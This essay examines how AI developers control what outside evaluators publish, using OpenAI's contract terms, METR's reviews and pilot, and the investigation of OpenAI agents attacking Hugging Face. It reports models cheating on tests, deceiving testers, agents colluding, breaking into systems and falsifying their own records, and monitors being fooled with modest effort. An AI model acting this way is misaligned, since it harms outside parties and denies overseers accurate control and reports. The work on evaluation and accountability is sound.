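The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer, list no grounds for refusal, name no one to settle disputes and make no exception for serious danger. If OpenAI does not answer, the tester still lacks the approval it needs to publish, whereas the UK template allows publication when a company does not respond. OpenAI says in its post that it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit its review to those purposes. The excerpts also do not specify whether a tester may announce that OpenAI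 has refused. A cautious lawyer would advise against it, since the refusal is information about OpenAI that the tester learned through the work.

### A finding in January and a launch in June

Suppose an evaluator tests a new OpenAI model in January 2027 and finds that it skips safety checks but reports that it ran them. The evaluator finds the same behaviour in a variant without refusals, which OpenAI made for testing and never releases. OpenAI launches the model in June 2027.

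Before the launch, the evaluator needs written approval to publish any of this. If the June model is the version it tested, the researcher's terms let the evaluator publish as soon as the model launches. Even then, the supplier's terms require approval, because the results are still work product although they no longer come from a non-public model.

The two versions may well differ, because OpenAI often gives testers early snapshots and keeps working on the model. In that case the January version never becomes public, and the launch doesn't free the evaluator to publish findings about it. The same is true of the stripped-down variant. Under the researcher's terms, the evaluator can wait until the two years run out in January 2029. Even this is slightly uncertain, because the two years start when one side discloses information to the other, and nobody disclosed the evaluator's own discovery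 to it. The supplier's terms have no such end date.

Trade secrets could last beyond 2029, and OpenAI's training notes might well still qualify. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the finding alone does, though it could say that learning which training method had gone wrong would save a rival money.

The evaluator can also repeat its test on the public model in June. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that evaluators may publish without approval if they test the deployed model independently. If the model still deceives its testers, customers will hear about it soon after the launch. But if OpenAI has fixed the problem, the evaluator will find nothing, and the public will not learn that the company's training had produced a deceptive model, which other developers using similar methods might have wanted to know.

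| Result | Supplier's terms | Researcher's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Any January result, before the launch | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| January version, launched unchanged | Still needs approval | Free from June 2027 |
| January version, altered before launch | Needs approval indefinitely | Needs approval until January 2029, or longer if a trade secret |
| Variant never released | Needs approval indefinitely | Needs approval until January 2029, or longer if a trade secret |
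| New, independent test of the launched model | Free, by OpenAI's answer to the survey | Free |

### METR's reports on two OpenAI models

METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, and OpenAI cites the resulting report as an example of work published after OpenAI reviewed it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* describes two kinds of evidence behind the assessment. An AI monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

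Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in a comment on the online forum LessWrong: details and specific language about the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. He added that none of them had changed METR's conclusions or tone. Readers therefore knew that OpenAI's assurances had counted in the model's favour, but could not examine all the details. That is a loss, because the value of a company's assurance depends on its exact wording.

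METR (2026) explained the arrangement more fully in its June 2026 report on a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the staff would check for confidential information and not approve the report's conclusions about safety. METR made no changes that it considered problematic. But it warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

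OpenAI approved a report that was unflattering to its model. METR had detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

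The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. This measurement is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR published both figures and said that neither was robust. If a reviewer had removed either figure, readers could have badly misjudged the model.

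So OpenAI seems to have used its power lightly in these two cases. It also names reports by two other evaluators, Apollo Research and Irregular, that were published after review. But these are all reports it approved, and if it refused any others, the confidentiality terms would probably keep the refusals secret. The understanding with METR was informal, and METR could not have enforced it.

### What other developers say about their terms

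In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked developers what publication arrangements had applied to their outside evaluators. OpenAI's answers match its contract, under which evaluators need its approval to publish pre-release results. OpenAI also has the final say over what goes into its system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model, though it first shows evaluators its summaries of their findings and lets them comment.

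Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, gave the most permissive answers. It said evaluators could publish without approval after release, and that it had committed in advance to reprinting an independent report without redactions. But it also selected an option under which the company publishes the report after possible redactions, and it did not name its evaluators, so nobody could check with them which answer was true. In the institute's next survey, Zhipu named a research academy under China's industry ministry as an evaluator and claimed only that evaluators could publish without approval after release.

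That later survey by the Future of Life Institute records that evaluators of Anthropic's and xAI's models may publish after "company review/possible redaction". Google DeepMind did not name its evaluators. Its staff wrote the reports from the evaluators' data and analyses, and the survey does not record whether the evaluators could publish separately. The survey found no mention of outside testing of the Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba models it covered.

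These are the companies' own descriptions, and the survey's wording doesn't separate prior approval from a chance to comment, which is the most important distinction. OpenAI selected the option about company review and explained that it meant prior approval. Anthropic and xAI may have meant either. The same ambiguity came up in a survey of drug-trial protocols.

In October 2026 Anthropic was more specific, saying that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports until they had established a working relationship. This is a natural way to build trust, but an evaluator gains the freedom to publish only once it has a working relationship with Anthropic that it could lose.

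### Why developers want approval

Developers want approval over what testers publish mainly because it lets them share more with testers. OpenAI gave GPT-5's testers early versions of the model and versions with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's reasoning, which can reveal scheming or deliberate underperformance that its answers would not. Rivals would like to see much of this. Reuters reports that the companies also fear that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to competitors, and one proposal was to bar an evaluator from working inside two developers at once.

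METR accepts part of this argument. It sees value in developers being able to share technical details in confidence, and thinks it is very reasonable for them to check reports for accidental leaks.

These reasons justify letting a developer remove particular secrets, but not letting it stop the whole report. OpenAI's other stated reason, factual accuracy, justifies less control, because a company can point out an error in a draft or publish a reply. The contract may reflect a view of testing as a service to the developer. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as a complement to developers' own, and a client that buys help with its internal decisions would expect to control the results. But OpenAI also presents the tests as a source of public trust, which is harder to reconcile with that much control.

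The hardest disputes are over information that is both valuable to rivals and necessary for judging the danger, such as the training notes in the example. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions. Better drafting cannot remove this conflict, so a contract needs to specify who resolves disputes and how quickly.

### The evaluators' own standard

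Two weeks after OpenAI published its excerpts, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, issued a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. The evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The standard requires, among other conditions, that the developer did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators complete a checklist to show whether they meet the conditions.

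SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, helped to develop AEF-1 and has published its own practices under it. It sends the developer a draft and redacts confidential business information that the developer identifies, if it is protected intellectual property. But developers have no authority to redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

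SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological details, even if the developer would let it publish them. It checks the material against a reference set called the BioTIER refusal set, or consults academics, civil society and governments, so that the developer does not decide what counts as hazardous.

Some gaps in a published report come from the evaluator rather than the developer. SecureBio, for example, keeps some test questions private and reports only summary scores, because a developer that knew the individual tasks could train its model to pass them.

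It is unclear how these practices fit with OpenAI's contract. SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models before release, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If SecureBio signed the published approval clause, its own policy does not override the clause, and OpenAI could block a report that SecureBio believes OpenAI has no authority over. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, or it may rely on OpenAI's restraint, as METR did. If the contract's terms are confidential, SecureBio may not be free to say which.

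A statement that redactions did not matter is also only as reliable as the evaluator that makes it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing an evaluator, and that its checks for conflicts of interest are too narrow. The checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but not whether they did so last year or are negotiating for a job there. The journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. In November 2026, METR could truthfully answer "No" to the employment question in an assessment of Anthropic even though one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with the company.

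Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this example, so the public could find out about the talks anyway. His criticism still shows that redaction rules have a limit, because an evaluator that hopes for a job or another contract can soften its first draft, leaving the developer nothing to redact.

### The letter and the auditing proposal

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for evaluators to work inside their firms, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the leaders of several evaluation organizations. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and the freedom to publish their findings and the evidence. A developer could ask for redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect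 critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.

The letter also asks developers to narrow their non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators disclose the terms they work under, and let them speak directly to the company's board. It asks that evaluators be protected from losing their funding over unflattering conclusions and from retaliatory lawsuits, a protection Dong and her co-authors did not have.

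Under these conditions, the evaluator in the example would remove the bank's account records because they contain customers' sensitive information, and the sequence of prompts to protect public safety. It would publish the finding that the model deceives its testers, because embarrassment is not a listed reason for removing information. It is less clear whether it could publish the training notes. They are intellectual property, but the letter does not define a "critical" interest or specify who decides whether the developer has one. If the developer decides, it could regain much of the power the letter is meant to take away. The letter also does not specify how long the time limit should be.

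Brundage and colleagues' proposal would address some of this by sending disputed redactions to arbitration, which would take the decision away from the developer. They also note that AI systems change so often that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, which is a reason to keep the review short. A 90-day wait, like the one the University of California allowed for drug studies, could outlast the model version an evaluator tested.

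Under the proposal, only part of the audit team would see secrets as sensitive as the training notes, and they would do so on the company's premises under a stricter non-disclosure agreement. This reduces the risk of a leak while still letting the auditors use the evidence to reach their conclusions. The published report would also state one of four levels of assurance, so that readers who could not see the evidence would know how thoroughly the auditors had been able to investigate. At the lower levels, auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

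Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to explain which risks or opportunities they are testing for and what kind of use the test represents. A dangerous answer that took an expert a week to extract poses a different risk from one that any customer might get. Readers of a redacted report need this context too, and an evaluator can usually provide it without revealing a secret.

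A developer that dislikes these terms can look for a less demanding evaluator, much as a drug company could try another medical school. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement and an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Until something like that exists, the evaluators' demands apply only if a developer agrees to them.

Developers have publicly accepted some of what evaluators ask for. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But according to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether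 it had made major redactions. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research in November not to request redactions simply because a finding was unfavourable.

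## METR's Frontier Risk Report: consent to the evidence but not to the report

Months before the evaluators wrote their letter, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see a good deal of confidential information, in a pilot that began in February 2026. Each company could decide which of its confidential information METR disclosed, but it had no right to approve the report or prevent its publication. METR published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May. It is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

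METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small one in February or March. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

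### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

METR had tried a narrower arrangement with Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions they take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic planned to publish the report with some passages removed. It gave METR the full and redacted versions and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions as well as the argument.

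METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines what kinds of information Anthropic redacted, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the redactions balanced Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the risk report. Anthropic had removed technical details, such as how it filters training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR agreed that these details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models. It also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers could be confident that nothing else was missing.

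Some of the redactions did matter. Anthropic's argument relied partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and Anthropic had redacted its evidence for this. METR recommended that it summarise the redacted evidence. The published report then disclosed, without giving the figure, that METR had seen and taken into account an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. METR had not been able to verify the estimate directly.

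METR's access also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure is a concern because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to leave out its real reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assurances, and it had interviewed only one employee to check them.

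A LessWrong post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, called this kind of scheme a great way to report on risks without leaking sensitive information. The scheme works best when the reviewer is willing to disagree in public, as METR was in its next review. Anthropic had redacted five passages from its report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) accepted that disclosing any of them would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding. But METR thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, and that a redaction Anthropic had attributed to public safety was partly about operational security.

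A reviewer that checks only the redactions can miss information that a company has summarised or left out. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a section on whether its models could automate scientific research. The section contained no redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including a survey of 16 of its staff. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published that evidence.

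Anthropic reported that none of the 16 people it asked believed Opus 4.6 met its threshold, which was roughly that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of them had at first given answers that suggested it might. Anthropic went back to all five, and in March METR wrote that they had all changed their answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR later learned from Anthropic's private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR could correct the count only because it had seen more than the published summary.

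METR (2026) judged in May that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research. Anthropic reviewed METR's drafts under a mutual non-disclosure agreement and had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews, but did not use it. In March METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about Anthropic's training, and in May Anthropic asked for no redactions.

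Anthropic had also let METR tell people about its review of the reports while it was under way. If a review had then failed to appear, outsiders could have asked why, which made the veto harder to use. METR wanted future agreements to let the company redact reviews but not veto them, and it got closer to that in the pilot.

### How the pilot worked

The pilot assessed each company as a whole, rather than one model at its release. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some, so a review timed to a release can come too late for the risks METR was studying.

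Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw written reasoning. It also told METR what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources to assess the situation between 16 February and 16 March.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public information about itself METR could disclose, and could have information removed or made anonymous. METR wrote the public report on that basis and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. It told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. Some companies commented, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

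In effect, each company could veto the disclosure of its own secrets but could only comment on the report itself. This is close to consenting to the conclusions in advance while keeping the right to object to particular details. It also avoids the blanket approval that OpenAI's published terms for suppliers require.

Some confidential facts are easier to disclose about a group than about one company. For example, METR reported that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This is a fact about the models' design, but a rival learns little from it because it applies to all four companies. It matters for safety because people who monitor the written reasoning have a good chance of catching a model that plans something harmful.

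The companies also allowed some unflattering material into the report. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Some of its evidence came from incidents the companies had reported to it privately. In a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started, a METR researcher had also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost at once.

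The evidence is harder to separate from the conclusion when the finding concerns one unreleased model. In the invented example, METR would regard the episode as a finding that the developer's model skips safety checks and falsely reports having run them. But the episode is also non-public information about the developer, and the pilot let companies remove or anonymise any such information. The developer could therefore have insisted that METR not name it, and might have been able to keep the episode out of the report. METR could still have taken the episode into account in its overall judgment of the risk. Readers would have learned that agents at leading companies sometimes deceive their testers, but perhaps not at which company this happened.

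### The redaction summary statement

The report opens with what METR calls a redaction summary statement, in which METR states that the companies removed nothing "important to our conclusions", except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can't tell on their own whether a missing passage is trivial or would change the whole assessment, but from the statement they at least know that someone has seen the missing material and taken responsibility for judging it.

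The statement is about METR's conclusions, however, and readers may have other questions. A bank choosing an AI supplier might care a lot about a weakness in one company's monitoring that made no difference to METR's view of the industry. The statement also does not list the kinds of material the companies removed, whereas Sato did so for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.

METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgment. The companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not note those removals individually. Removing such details can make a claim less convincing without making it false. If a company removes the most vivid of several examples of deception, METR can truthfully state that its conclusion has not changed, but a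 sceptical reader will be less worried than METR is.

The statement also cannot cover information that a company never showed to METR. It refers only to "participating companies", which presumably leaves out any company that withdrew.

METR has since had to give readers a much less reassuring statement. In November 2026 it published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and warned that the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers have to take that conclusion largely on trust, but they know this. The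 warning also makes METR's more favourable statement in May easier to believe, because it suggests that METR does not give the same assurance every time.

### Silent exit

A company could leave the pilot for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce that it had left. Companies gave this approval after METR had prepared the private reports, so a company could apparently learn what METR had found before deciding whether to stay. This considerably weakens the advance consent. Although a company could not veto the report, it could keep its non-public information out of it by leaving.

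The invented example of ten tested models also applies to ten companies. If three of the four companies with bad results withdraw quietly, readers see one bad result in seven instead of four in ten. Even an honest summary of the redactions would not correct this impression, because nobody redacted anything from the seven remaining results.

Now suppose the evaluator announces the three withdrawals. Readers still do not know what it found at those companies, but they know that between one and four of the ten had bad results, or 10% to 40%. If they also know that the three companies saw their results before withdrawing, they have reason to suspect the true rate is nearer the top of that range.

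Companies may also withdraw for innocent reasons, for example because they cannot find a way to protect a valuable secret. If one of the six companies with good results withdraws too, readers see six results, one of them bad, and four withdrawals. A reader who assumes that every withdrawal hides a bad result will estimate the rate of bad results at 50%, when it is actually 40%. The error would be larger if the withdrawals were not disclosed, because the reader would see one bad result in six, or 17%, and would not know how many results were missing.

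Announcing departures would also give companies more reason to stay and accept a moderately bad report, because leaving would look suspicious. But it would give them more reason not to join in the first place, which is presumably why METR offered a silent exit for an exercise that no company had tried before. An evaluator could compromise by publishing how many companies joined and how many finished, without naming those that left. This would work reasonably well with ten companies, but with five it would protect nobody, because outsiders could easily guess which large developer was missing.

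All four companies that METR named stayed to the end. Readers cannot know whether a fifth started and then left. METR's website lists Amazon, along with the four participants, among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but this is no evidence that Amazon joined this pilot or left it. Letting companies withdraw silently can therefore be unfair to those that never took part, since they cannot easily prove that they did not withdraw.

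METR's secrecy rules would make it difficult for its staff to clear this up. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover METR's relationships with developers as well as their technical secrets. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on it may know which company made it. The policy warns staff against even confirming that METR lacks access to something, because this reveals information by exclusion. The same reasoning applies to withdrawals. If METR announced this year that nobody had withdrawn and said nothing next year, readers would infer that somebody had.

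These precautions have a good purpose, because METR holds information that competitors and hackers would like to have. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. But the reviews of Anthropic's reports showed that an evaluator can protect a company's technical secrets without concealing that the company took part. People knew that METR was doing those reviews, even though Anthropic could block publication. Companies in the pilot could not block publication, but they could leave without anyone knowing.

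If a fifth company had dropped out, METR's finding that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment would still hold, because the evidence from the four participants is enough to support it. The more reassuring finding, that agents could not have made such a deployment highly robust, would be supported only for those four, because the company that left might have had the most capable agents or the weakest monitoring.

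### Keeping the companies willing to take part

METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR's work depends on good relations with the companies, and it says this influenced the silent exit and its decisions about which redactions to contest.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Any careful author would cut such claims. The omissions would bias the report only if METR kept equally weak claims that flattered the companies, and readers cannot check whether it did.

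Readers probably lost more from METR's decision to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, on capabilities or on safety. As with the UK AI Security Institute's colour-coded results, customers cannot tell which company has a particular weakness, and that company has less reason to fix it. This was a reasonable concession to get four competitors to take part in a first attempt, but it would be harder to justify once such assessments were routine.

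METR does not accept funding from AI companies, though it discloses that they give it significant free use of their models. It depends more on the access they grant. A reader who commented on the report's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is probably right while participation is voluntary. A company that wants the public to trust it benefits from METR's assessment, but it can usually find another evaluator, whereas METR has no substitute for a company like Anthropic.

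METR has nevertheless obtained better terms since the pilot. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own employees have, and gave up its right to block what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, Anthropic may request removals only in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of information Anthropic has removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

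These categories may not protect the training notes in the invented example, because the stage of training at which a behaviour appeared and the data that preceded it are not architectural details.

So far METR is the only evaluator Anthropic has given this level of access. Evaluators on a middle tier receive less information but may also publish without approval. SecureBio and others carry out narrow reviews on the lowest tier, and UA.News reports that they still need Anthropic's permission to publish their results.

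## The investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages about how to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out their findings and the terms on which OpenAI let them publish. In METR's pilot, a company could ask METR to report an awkward fact about the participating companies as a group, without naming any of them. That was impossible here because everybody knew the agents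 were OpenAI's.

### The terms

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the investigation would cover 26 June to 13 July and answer seven questions. The questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions in a plan METR had just published for investigating such incidents.

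METR wanted outside investigators to run the models involved, search the training data and work out how the misbehaviour arose, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR expected this to take weeks or months, and accepted that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI agreed only to a narrower investigation, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done anything worse, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The investigators also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

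The investigation's dates also excluded important events. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and after 13 July they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI disclosed these events in its own technical report, but the investigators did not check its account.

The investigators listed the questions that OpenAI had kept out of the agreement, because these exclusions, unlike redactions, left no gap in the report to mark. They could do this because OpenAI had agreed at the outset that they could describe the scope and terms of their work.

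OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Almost everything the investigators learned came from non-public records, so in principle OpenAI could have removed most of their findings. But it could not have concealed how narrow the investigation was. It had also announced in July that METR would assess the incident, so people would have noticed if no report appeared, as with METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

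The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 of free access to its models to analyse the records. They had six days to get through more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

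### Three visits instead of one

The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and received about 200 more when they asked for broader data. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know what was missing. On 3 August they proposed a fuller set of data, but offered to carry on without it if they could describe the limitation clearly. OpenAI chose to proceed without the fuller set, which was quicker, and invited them back for two days to ask questions and continue their analysis.

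On that second visit, the investigators discovered that they had transcripts of only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated their analysis on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. It then assembled a much more complete set of transcripts and invited the investigators back for another two days. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe contain over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board in the week of the attack.

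OpenAI may simply have wanted a better report, but the investigators' right to describe the limits of their evidence probably helped. Without the extra time, OpenAI would have had to publish alongside a document warning that most of the relevant activity was missing. The extra time also changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own records, which affected about 7% of the transcripts. A report written after two days would have missed this even if OpenAI had redacted nothing.

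### What OpenAI removed

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and the investigators chose which to keep. They paraphrased others, using curly brackets to distinguish each paraphrase from the agents' own words. They put angle brackets around any part whose meaning they were unsure of.

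Exact words matter most when the question is what an agent understood. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Readers can judge this reasoning for themselves. The investigators also found an agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, but they only paraphrase its reasoning, so readers cannot tell whether "malicious" was the agent's word or the investigators'.

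Because of the limit, one piece of evidence was left out altogether. In this passage, an agent considered whether a new way of falsifying its records would fool the test's scorer. The passage bore directly on one of the investigators' seven questions, whether the agents tried to conceal what they did. But it was not among the thirty, and the investigators were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

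OpenAI has a plausible interest in limiting these excerpts, because rivals might learn about its training methods from them. But limiting the number of excerpts is a crude way to protect that information, since the thirty-first excerpt is not necessarily more sensitive than the first.

OpenAI also had the investigators remove figures. They could say only that the experiments involved at least tens of thousands of agents, and they replaced each agent's budget (how much work it could do before it had to stop) with words such as "large". They also had to redact part of one leading agent's name, which appears as "PHASEONE[big]", presumably because the name referred to its budget.

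Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI's own investigation found agents behaved worst when they had a great deal of time and computation to spend on a task that might be impossible. Other developers planning similar tests would want to know what budgets led to this behavior, but the investigators' redaction summary statement, like the one in METR's Frontier Risk Report, covers only what was important to their own conclusions.

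The investigators also estimated how much of the agents' activity was missing from the records because restarts of their computing environments had erased it. One calculation gave 7.5%, but they thought this was too high and settled on 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons. The redaction matters little here because the records were nearly complete on either figure. If the two figures had been 10% and 60%, the same redaction would have made the estimate almost useless to readers.

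The investigators note that OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, which is the most awkward of the redactions. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, both of which might help to explain what happened. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had removed this information from the investigators' report. OpenAI was entitled to release its own information in its own words. But because it controlled both documents, it could decide which facts about the cause the public would hear from outsiders and which it would hear only from OpenAI.

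OpenAI sent comments or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August. This was fast compared with drug research, where a sponsor can take months to comment on a paper. In response to OpenAI's feedback, the investigators corrected errors and also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The report marks redactions with brackets but does not list these other changes. Some may well have been improvements, but readers cannot see where a sentence was softened.

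### The fear of not being invited back

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outside researchers after future incidents. They write that this worry, along with METR's need for good relationships with companies, affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They add that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions on the questions in scope.

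The investigators applied the deterrence argument from *Critical Mass* to their own writing. They had nobody to test whether the danger was real or how much caution it justified.

The findings suggest that the caution had limits. The investigators reported that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, rarely stopped because of ethical doubts, and never tried to alert a human. If the investigators had mainly wanted to please OpenAI, they would have softened these points first. But their assurance covers only the claims they made, and readers do not know which redactions they chose not to contest or which criticisms they left out.

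The investigators' worry about deterrence is most realistic for incidents that the public would otherwise never hear about. In this case, Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Once OpenAI had admitted this, it needed an outside account, because few people would have relied on its word alone. A harsh report would not have removed that need. But a developer that discovers something similar inside its own systems, with no outside victim, can avoid criticism by not inviting anyone to investigate.

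Critics of the arrangement thought outside investigation should be compulsory. They argued that a report cannot be independent if its subject can redact it and refuse the investigators access next time. Some wanted a law that would require an investigation whenever an incident passed a set level of severity, and would give investigators access and editorial independence like the NTSB's.

Such a law would remove the investigators' main reason for caution, since the developer could not punish them by withholding the next invitation. It could also let them set their own dates and questions. But it would probably make employees less candid. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the investigators in some depth, and they might have said less if they had expected legal consequences. That would be a real loss but probably a tolerable one, because manufacturers' engineers still help the NTSB with investigations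 that their employers have no power to stop.

The threshold of severity would be harder to set. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July they found a more serious compromise, but the leaders responsible for responding did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. If the duty had depended on OpenAI's own judgment of severity, it might not have applied until after the attack on Hugging Face. METR proposes that companies log all such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work, which would partly solve this problem. If a regulator could also read the log, the developer would not be the only one deciding which incidents were the worst.

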